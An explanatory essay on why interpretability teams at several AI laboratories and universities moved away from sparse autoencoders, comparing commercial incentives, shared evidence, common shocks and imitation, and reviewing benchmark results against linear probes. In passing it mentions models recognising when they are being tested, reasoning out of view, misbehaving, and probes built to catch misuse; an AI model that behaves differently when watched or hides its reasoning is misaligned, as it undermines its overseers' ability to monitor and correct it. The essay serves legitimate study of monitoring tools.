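# Why interpretability teams moved away from sparse autoencoders: comparing laboratories with different commercial incentives

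## What sparse autoencoders are and who invested in them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another neural network as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their answers, adopted SAEs to interpret large language models. Between 2023 and 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all build such models, put staff and computing power into the method. So did academic groups and Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. From 2025 on most of them changed course, at different times and in different directions. They may have done so because they all saw the same findings, or because they faced different commercial pressures.

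### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. These lists are the model's activations, and a neuron is a single position in such a list. In language models, a neuron seems rarely to stand for just one concept, so labelling the neurons is not enough to interpret the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the team's own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

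The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts' representations overlap. Each concept has a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, and is present to the extent that the activations contain that pattern. A space of *n* dimensions can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because the angles are not exact, an active concept makes others look faintly active too. This interference is tolerable if most concepts are absent most of the time.

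In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

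*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show why the decomposition depends on sparsity. Let red, green and blue be three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three cancel out, so a dark red and a medium salmon, which contains all three colours, land on the same point and cannot be told apart. But if at most two of the three colours may be present at once, each point corresponds to only one mixture. The paper also proves how many active concepts can be identified in an idealised case, where concepts are either on or off and their directions are well spread. With *d* neurons and *n* concepts, one linear step followed by a cut-off almost always identifies the active concepts when their number is up to the order of *d*/log *n*. For a guarantee that covers every possible combination, the limit falls to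 the order of √*d*. These theorems take the directions as known, whereas an SAE has to learn them.

Superposition is probably not the only reason that neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's team first tried to build networks without superposition, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still mixed concepts. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Suppose four concepts never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and a single neuron can only fire or stay silent. If it fires for one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. The team gave up on redesigning models and turned to decomposing the activations of existing ones.

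### How an SAE works

Researchers run a language model over a large body of text and save the activations from one place inside it. They train the SAE on these saved vectors alone, with no labels to say what the text is about. For an activation vector *x*, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset *b*, multiplies by a matrix of weights *E*, adds further offsets *c*, and replaces every negative result with zero (ReLU). The result *z* holds one number for each latent, or item in the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than neurons, and for any token nearly all latents are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *D* is one latent's direction in activation space. The decoder scales each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to get *x̂*, an approximation of the original vector.

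Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. The other term, the sum of the latents' values, penalises explanations that use many latents or large ones. The researcher picks λ, which sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity.

In this example, the three colour directions form a dictionary of three latents, and the activation vector is (2, 1.73). *b* is zero, each offset in *c* is −0.1, and λ is 0.1. The numbers below are rounded.

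| Latent | Encoder weights | Result before ReLU | Latent's value | Direction | Contribution to x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0.58) | 2.9 | 2.9 | (1, 0) | (2.90, 0) |
| Green | (0, 1.15) | 1.9 | 1.9 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.95, 1.65) |
| Blue | (0, −1.15) | −2.1 | 0 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (1.95, 1.65), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.48, for a loss of 0.49. Setting red to 3 and green to 2 reproduces the original exactly, but the loss is 0.50. Using all three latents, at 4, 3 and 1, is also exact, but the loss is 0.80. The penalty excludes the three-latent reading, as intended, but it also pulls the remaining values a little below their true size.

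That shrinkage is one reason later designs changed the penalty. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed it and kept only the *k* largest latents for each token, a design called TopK. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU design gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. Both designs keep the same basic structure of encoder, sparse latents and decoder.

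An SAE's latents come without names, so researchers interpret one by collecting the texts on which it is most active, guessing at a concept, and then changing the latent's value to see whether the model's output changes as the guess predicts. Many papers call the latents "features", the same word they use for the concepts that the language model supposedly represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses "latent" to keep the two apart. The distinction matters because much of the later dispute over SAEs concerns whether the latents are the model's own concepts or a convenient redescription.

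### Probes, steering vectors and transcoders

Much of the case for or against SAEs rests on comparison with three other methods, two of them simpler and one closely related.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one labelled property, such as whether a request is harmful. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the idea in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train a probe, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch misuse, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

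A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained one by subtracting a model's activations for the word "Hate" from its activations for "Love". When they added this vector to the model's activations, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

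A transcoder has almost the same design as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the output of a block of neurons from that block's input, rather than to rebuild its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace steps of computation. With transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's value times a fixed number given by the trained weights.

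Unlike probes and steering vectors, an SAE does not need someone to name the property in advance, which was much of its appeal to people worried about properties that nobody had thought to look for. A probe also reveals less about how a model works than its accuracy suggests. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by an Anthropic interpretability researcher, gives the example of a layer in an image network that detects snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer will find a "dog detector" even if the network only forms the concept of a dog's head in a later layer.

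### The investment of 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

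In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether SAEs would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and images. Others responded to security flaws in code, deception and flattery, although the paper cautions against reading much into their existence alone. Scaling SAEs had been "a major priority" for the team over the preceding eight months.

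OpenAI followed about two weeks later. Its Superalignment Interpretability team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens. In its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that many latents remained hard to interpret and that fully covering a frontier model might take billions or trillions of them.

Google DeepMind aimed for breadth with Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of two of its open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and selected layers of a larger one. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and the full set, with versions at different sparsity levels, has more than 2,000 SAEs. Training took more than a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Lieberum and colleagues released the SAEs for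 free because the cost had kept researchers outside industry from doing this work. Linear probes are cheap enough to train without such a subsidy, which matters when judging what SAEs have delivered.

Goodfire was the last to invest in SAEs and committed the most to them relative to its size. Contrary Research dates its founding to June 2024. One of its three founders, Tom McGrath, had earlier started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. Goodfire raised $7 million in seed funding that summer, and in December it launched Ember, a paid interface that used SAEs to let developers inspect and adjust the internals of Meta's Llama models. In January 2025 the company released the SAEs themselves, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

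These institutions had close ties. Hoagy Cunningham co-wrote both the independent SAE paper and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire's next funding round, which raised $50 million, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Ideas and disappointment could both spread quickly between them. If several of them reached the same judgement on SAEs, that is weaker evidence than the same judgement from groups with no contact.

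### Three meanings of a move away

A pivot is a documented change in what a team works on. "Moving away" from SAEs refers to three separate decisions.

One way a team can move away from SAEs is to stop research aimed at improving them, such as work on better training recipes, larger dictionaries or new measures of quality. During the period of investment, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them. A team that drops such goals has moved away in this sense, even if it still uses its existing SAEs.

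Teams can also stop using SAEs as a tool. In 2024, OpenAI hoped that its SAE latents would soon help to monitor and steer language models, and planned to test this on its frontier models. Within months, Goodfire was selling access to SAE latents. If a team later uses a probe or a plain prompt for monitoring or steering instead, it has abandoned SAEs as a tool, even if it still publishes research on them. This is often hard for outsiders to confirm, because companies do not describe every tool they use internally.

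The largest step is to give up full understanding as a goal. SAEs were a means to that goal, and Olah described the hope behind them in May 2023. If researchers could overcome superposition and find all of a model's features, they might be able to check every one and support claims such as "a model will never lie". Olah called the idea highly speculative and said it had a significant chance of failing. Research with this aim is called ambitious interpretability. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers judge their work by whether it helps with a concrete safety task, whatever the method. A team may still aim for full understanding after replacing SAEs with transcoders, or give up that aim and keep using SAEs where they suit the task.

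## The rival explanations and what each predicts

A team may drop a method because it learned that the method works badly, or because its employer wanted something else. Either explanation, if stated loosely, fits almost any record. Testing them requires specifying what each predicts when research findings and business pressure favor different decisions, and considering other causes that could produce the same pattern.

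### Four explanations

The shared-evidence explanation is that teams moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they all learned of the same findings. It predicts that a team that knew the findings would have moved at about the same time even if its employer had sold a different product or none. The explanation is wrong if teams moved before they knew of the findings, or if well-informed groups without a product mostly kept improving SAEs.

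According to the incentive explanation, each team moved away from sparse autoencoders because of what its institution sells, needs or rewards. If so, the same researchers, reading the same papers at a different employer, would have kept working on sparse autoencoders or chosen different replacements. The explanation is wrong if institutions in very different businesses moved away at about the same time and adopted the same replacements. Universities also have incentives, such as publications, grants and jobs for their students at AI companies, but these differ from the commercial pressure a product creates.

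A common shock is an outside event that affects all institutions at once, rather than a finding about SAEs or product pressure at one firm. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains the change at Anthropic by citing two developments that could be common shocks. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and AI systems have misbehaved in ways that someone has to investigate. Such developments could make a long research programme look too slow even if SAEs worked as well as hoped.

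The fourth explanation is that some teams imitated others whose judgement they trust, or with whom they share staff and co-authors. This can be reasonable, since a small group cannot rerun every experiment. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability blamed the field's "genius worship culture" for one approach's years of dominance. The same deference could lead teams to abandon an approach as quickly as they adopted it.

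More than one of these explanations can be true. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the post announcing the Google DeepMind team's pivot, cites both rapid AI progress (a common shock) and the field's record of successes and failures (shared evidence) as reasons. Each explanation is best read as a claim about the main cause, the one without which most of these teams would still be doing what they did in 2024.

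| Explanation | When a team moves | Do groups without a product move? | What replaces SAEs | Would a better SAE bring the team back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Soon after it learns of the findings | Yes, at about the same time | Whatever did better in the comparisons, or avoids the defect found | Yes |
| Incentives | Around product launches, reorganisations or funding rounds | No, or much later | Different things in different businesses | Only if it served the business |
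| Common shock | Soon after the event, whatever the state of SAE research | Yes, if the event bears on their work | Work on the problem the event raised, perhaps still using SAEs | Only if it helped with the new problem |
| Imitation | After a respected or connected group | Yes if connected; isolated groups carry on | Whatever the leading group chose | When the leading group returned |

The timing predictions are hard to use because researchers often know a result before it is public. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the main negative results, and two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. Their team could have moved before the paper appeared without contradicting the shared-evidence explanation. Announcements also come late. The Google DeepMind post of December 2025 and Lindsey's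 of December 2026 each describe a shift over the preceding year. A gap of a few months between a finding and an announcement is therefore weak evidence for any of the explanations.

The date also depends on which decision counts, because a company can drop full decomposition as its main programme while people attached to it still build new SAEs. In June 2026, half a year before Lindsey's post, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included work by members of its fellows programme on a new variant, "turn-averaged" SAEs, and called SAEs a valuable tool.

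Groups without a product offer the best way to distinguish the incentive explanation from the other three. They don't help distinguish shared evidence from a common shock, because both predict that such groups would move away from sparse autoencoders. Imitation predicts the same for groups with close ties to a company. The most informative groups would have no product, no ties to the companies and a good knowledge of the findings, but there are few of them in such a small field.

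The shared-evidence explanation is weakest at predicting what teams replace SAEs with. If SAEs lose to linear probes at detecting harmful requests, a team that wants a detector will use probes. A team that wants to understand the whole network learns only that SAEs may not be the right method, and it might try transcoders or something different. Teams with different goals could therefore respond to the same finding in different ways, so it helps to compare a team's replacement with the goals it stated before the findings came in. If the goal changed along with the method, a finding about SAEs cannot explain the whole change.

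In a March 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they could imagine returning to SAE research if some of its core problems saw significant progress. The evidence on whether a team would return is mostly statements like this, which are easy to make. The evidence that would count is whether a team that left over a particular defect tests an SAE that is supposed to have fixed it.

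### How commercial pressure reaches a research team

Managers can usually get researchers to drop a method without ordering them to, because they decide how many people a team may hire, with which skills, whether to replace those who leave, and how much computing power the team gets. SAEs need far more computing power than linear probes do, which leaves less for training and running the company's products. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. If so, companies should underinvest most in safety research that is expensive and slow to produce results.

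A tight budget is not in itself a commercial motive, though, since a university group would also stop funding an expensive method that delivered little. The incentive explanation needs more specific evidence, such as a cut that came before the disappointing results, or one that spared equally unproductive work closer to the product. Internal budgets would show such cuts, but companies rarely publish them by team.

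Publication approval affects what outsiders can see more than what a team does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. It cites press reports that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. When a company stops publishing on SAEs, it may have stopped the work or may only be withholding the results. Approval may also bias the published record, because a negative result about a tool that no product uses is of little use to competitors and so probably gets through review more easily than a discovery that makes models better or cheaper to run.

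Commercial pressure reaches interpretability teams most directly through requests from product and deployment staff. Strauss and colleagues describe corporate research teams becoming tightly integrated with product teams, and link the fall in Google DeepMind's papers to its change from a pure research laboratory into the home of the Gemini models. People preparing a release need a misuse detector or an audit by a certain date, and a programme meant to explain the whole network years later does not help them. But it is often unclear whether such a request is commercial. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team now helps to investigate unwanted behaviour by models and explain its causes publicly. A company would want this work done to reassure its customers, but people with no stake in the company would want it too.

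Investors may influence a company's research without asking for anything, because the research has to fit what the company tells them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned stock market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues, however, that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

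A company that sells itself to investors on safety has a reason to prefer safety work with visible results. Lindsey's post came about five weeks after the filing, but the shift it describes had been under way for a year. Preparations for a listing also start well before the filing, so the dates of the two public documents don't show whether the shift or the preparations began first inside the company.

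Incentives can also act earlier, by influencing which test of a method counts as fair. Drug trials offer a parallel. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or the same drug at a different dose. Even if all those trials were accurate, a doctor would still not know from them whether a competitor's drug worked better.

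The disputed test of SAEs is probing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared how well SAE latents and linear probes detected harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. The linear probes did better. The team had wanted a task that was objectively measurable, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an edge. Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected to the test because even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not yield a detector that works better on unfamiliar cases. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a detector may rely on. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that SAEs, if justified on practical grounds, should help with tasks people care about, and that a large gap on one such task was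 still evidence against them.

A company with a chatbot also needs to detect harmful requests. If that need is why the task was a priority, then incentives influenced the verdict on SAEs without distorting any of the numbers, and the shared evidence was partly a product of incentives. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the same worry. It argues that when interpretability has to compete with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, work survives if it performs well enough, whether or not it produces any understanding. A more sympathetic commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought that short measurable tasks suited a large laboratory particularly well, because it has the resources to tackle a series of them.

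Unlike the drug companies, which chose comparisons that made their own products look good, Google DeepMind compared a method it had invested in heavily with a strong rival, and published the result even though its method lost. If it were simply biased in favour of its own work, we would expect the opposite. It may still have been biased towards tasks that matter to the company. We can check for this by seeing whether groups with no chatbot independently chose the same tests.

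### What studies of industrial research have measured

Strauss and colleagues made the closest available comparison between company and university research on AI safety. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to high-risk topics such as misinformation, medicine, finance and persuasion.

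Only 4% of the company papers touched on those topics, compared with 6% of the university papers. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, although the universities published only about 2.3 times as many papers overall. Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what the companies study. But the companies published 24 papers on hallucinations, coding errors and other failures of accuracy, compared with the universities' 28. As a share of all their papers, that is about twice the universities' rate. Inaccurate answers make a product worse for the people who pay for it, so this finding fits the incentive explanation better than it fits a general reluctance to study risk. The counts are small and exclude any work the companies didn't publish.

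The study is weaker on causes. Besides commerce, Strauss and colleagues name a second influence, a concern with existential risk that leads researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. Counts of papers cannot separate the two. They also cannot show a change of method, because the study sorts papers by subject and its data end in March 2025, when most of the pivots were only beginning.

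Imitation deserves to be taken seriously as an explanation because many people read about it when companies change direction. Company papers had 78 citations each on average, compared with 22 for university papers. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found a related pattern in an earlier period. By several measures, the diversity of topics in arXiv preprints grew as deep learning emerged, then stagnated and perhaps began to fall. Companies concentrated on a narrower range of topics than universities did, mainly techniques useful to the digital economy such as language, vision and information retrieval. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also had comparatively narrow profiles.

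This weakens what should be the clearest test of the incentive explanation. A university laboratory that drops SAEs has no product of its own, but the commercial needs of its company collaborators may still have shaped its agenda. Smaller or less connected institutions are the better comparison, and the same study suggests that they help keep the field diverse.

Research on sponsorship has a longer record in medicine and nutrition, where a "funding effect" means that industry-sponsored studies are more likely to favour the sponsor, regardless of the quality of their methods. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* calls this effect well established across scientific fields. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* explains that it can occur even with good methods, because the sponsor's interest may affect how researchers frame the question,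 how they actually run the study, and whether they report it fully. Sponsorship can also shift research agendas. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects funded by the food industry, in which 40% focused on lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% on highly processed food.

These findings make commercial influence plausible, but they apply only partly to SAEs. In the typical medical case, an outside sponsor pays for a study of something it sells. Goodfire was the only institution compared here that sold access to SAE latents, so a funding effect in the strict sense would predict favorable reports about SAEs only there. Shifted agendas are a closer comparison for the model developers, because they sell language models and interpretability is one of many things they might fund.

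Even in health research, the evidence on whether industry shapes research agendas is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found universities skewing their work towards private needs when they collaborated with industry, while others found no significant skew. Both groups of studies relied on surveys, interviews or case studies, and researchers may overlook outside influences when they explain their own choices. The posts in which interpretability teams explain their pivots have the same weakness, because a researcher can sincerely report that the evidence was decisive without knowing why that evidence, rather than some other, was considered.

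### Why the comparison is only partly a natural experiment

No one can assign research teams to employers at random, so the best substitute is a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign the groups almost at random. In the 1850s John Snow compared London households supplied by two water companies, one of which had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. Both companies' pipes ran down the same streets, and a household's supplier had little to do with its wealth or habits. Cholera struck far more often in the houses with the dirtier water, so the water was the obvious cause.

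Comparing laboratories can show the effect of commercial pressure only if that pressure differs for reasons unrelated to what a team does about SAEs. The pressure differs between a company with a chatbot, a startup that sells interpretability and a university, but researchers and employers chose each other partly because of their views on interpretability. People who believed strongly in interpretability were more likely to join a team devoted to it, or to found a company on it. If such a team kept working on SAEs longer than others, its members' convictions might explain the delay just as well as its revenue would.

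The cases also have to be independent, as Snow's thousands of households more or less were. Five institutions would be a small sample even if they were independent, and these five are closely linked. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities across AI research in general, but research on SAEs looks different. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how Kantamneni and Engels, who were joint first authors on the 2025 study, did the work under Nanda in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Engels also co-wrote Google DeepMind's pivot announcement. The 2025 study therefore came partly from the same people as Google DeepMind's results, though it could be mistaken for an outside check on them.

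The companies are also linked. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for Google DeepMind's new approach using Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. If Goodfire changes its methods during such talks, it is hard to tell whether the change reflects its own incentives or OpenAI's.

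Comparing the laboratories can still be useful, because their businesses differ, as do the dates when they moved away from sparse autoencoders and the methods they adopted instead. Some of the best evidence may come from a single laboratory whose circumstances change for reasons unrelated to interpretability, such as a reorganisation or the loss of a manager. The team's members and their convictions stay much the same, so a change in what they work on is easier to attribute to the new circumstances.

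### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule states how far an observation should shift belief between two explanations. In odds form, for explanations A and B and an observation E, it is

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The left side is the odds of A against B once E is known. The first fraction on the right is the odds before E is known. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. If E fits both explanations equally well, the odds don't change, even if E fits A perfectly.

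Suppose, using invented figures, that the shared-evidence and incentives explanations start at even odds, and a university group stops improving SAEs three months after a damaging paper. If this had a 60% chance of happening under shared evidence and a 20% chance under incentives, the odds become 3 to 1 for shared evidence. If a second, unconnected group does the same, they become 9 to 1. But if the same professor runs both groups, the second was almost bound to follow the first under either explanation, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay near 3 to 1. Counting linked institutions as separate cases would make the evidence look about three times as strong as it is.

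The same rule applies to all four explanations. Suppose the first group's move also had a 50% chance under a common shock and a 30% chance under imitation. If all four explanations started out equally likely, the odds of shared evidence, incentives, common shock and imitation are now 6 : 2 : 5 : 3. Shared evidence is three times as likely as incentives but only slightly more likely than a common shock, which we would have missed if we had compared only shared evidence and incentives.

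The probabilities are judgements, and anyone who sets them after looking at the record can get almost any answer, so it is safer to set them beforehand, at least roughly. For instance, a team is likely to say that SAEs disappointed it under all four explanations, since a scientific reason is the most respectable one to give whatever the real cause. Such a statement should therefore shift the odds very little. If a well-informed group with no product kept improving SAEs for years, that would shift the odds a good deal further, and against the shared-evidence explanation.

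## Dating the scientific evidence for and against sparse autoencoders

Scientific findings can explain why teams moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only if they were strong enough and came early enough. Most of the findings concern one of two tasks. The first is detecting or changing a concept researchers already know matters, such as harmful intent. Researchers can label examples of the concept, and the alternatives to an SAE are linear probes, steering vectors, further training and plain prompts. The second is discovering concepts researchers did not know to look for. This was much of the appeal of SAEs, but discovery is hard to score, so most published tests have used known concepts.

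### Warnings before 2025

Some reasons to doubt SAEs predate their use on language models. Very different dictionaries may rebuild the same activations about equally well, so a low training loss does not show that the latents match the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to mathematical work from 2012 to 2015 on learning sparse dictionaries in general. Learning such a dictionary is computationally intractable and, under weak conditions, need not have a unique solution.

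In a series of posts in early 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued that interpretability tools should be judged against other methods on practical engineering tasks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote a paper that year in favour of studying how models represent high-level concepts, instead of building up from neurons and circuits. Neither had tested SAEs. But anyone with an SAE and a labelled dataset could already have run the comparisons with linear probes that later counted most against SAEs, since linear probes were seven years old by then. The timing of the evidence therefore depended partly on when researchers chose to run those comparisons.

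Few people tested in 2024 whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped with practical tasks. By early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies that had found they didn't help. In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger reported that SAE latents were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography in GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. In October 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy's *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* described an attempt to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology while keeping their other knowledge.

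To exclude lucky guesses, Farrell and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect, but forcing it to a large negative value whenever it became active worked. On one question, this took the model from being nearly certain of the right answer to being nearly certain of a wrong one.

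The rival method retrained some of the model's weights, using one set of texts it should forget and another it should retain. SAEs could remove about as much knowledge and did less damage to the model's prediction of ordinary web text, but they did more damage to its answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. One model retrained with the rival method answered "A" to 62% of the questions. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening with them would have to change a great deal.

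The evidence in favour of SAEs was equally limited. Kantamneni and colleagues list three case studies from 2024, in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, find unwanted features in a model that scores answers, and stop a model from writing regular expressions (code patterns for searching text). Each relied on a single example. In October Anthropic also reported that SAEs slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse on one dataset.

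### Tests on known concepts in early 2025

Three much larger comparisons appeared between January and March 2025. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering for 500 concepts at four places in two Gemma models. Its concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope's latents, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it. The rival methods could learn from 144 examples per concept.

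They scored detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero.

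| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |

In steering, SAEs did much worse than prompting, but so did every simple vector, and SAEs did better than linear probes. In detection, much of their deficit came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Linear artificial tomography, the critics' own alternative from the paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, did about as poorly as SAEs on this test.

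Kantamneni and colleagues followed in February with a test on 113 labelled datasets. They expected SAEs to help in four conditions where an ordinary probe should struggle: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In the main design, they simulated a practitioner who tries five standard methods, picks whichever does best on validation data, and applies it to fresh test data. They then added SAE probes to the practitioner's options to see whether the test score rose. With plentiful data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes produced no meaningful gain in the harder conditions either.

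One latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", picked out the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, the AUC dropped to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label did not indicate that the latent would fail on unfamiliar data like this.

Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that a weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are. Anthropic had obtained a favourable result using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

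They then compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. This probably mattered more than the defeats themselves to a team deciding whether to keep improving SAEs, because reconstruction error had been falling for over a year with little practical benefit.

### Google DeepMind's study of harmful intent

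In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a comparison of SAE latents and linear probes on harmful requests, which tested one concept in much greater depth. They counted a prompt as harmful whether or not the model complied. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and validated them on 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included disguises absent from training. These out-of-distribution prompts tested whether a detector had learned the concept or only the quirks of its training data. Some prompts looked harmful but were not, which made the task harder.

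The team expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe, which is a linear probe on the full activation vector, uses thousands of numbers and can pick up accidental patterns. A probe restricted to a few interpretable latents should have to rely on the concept it is meant to detect.

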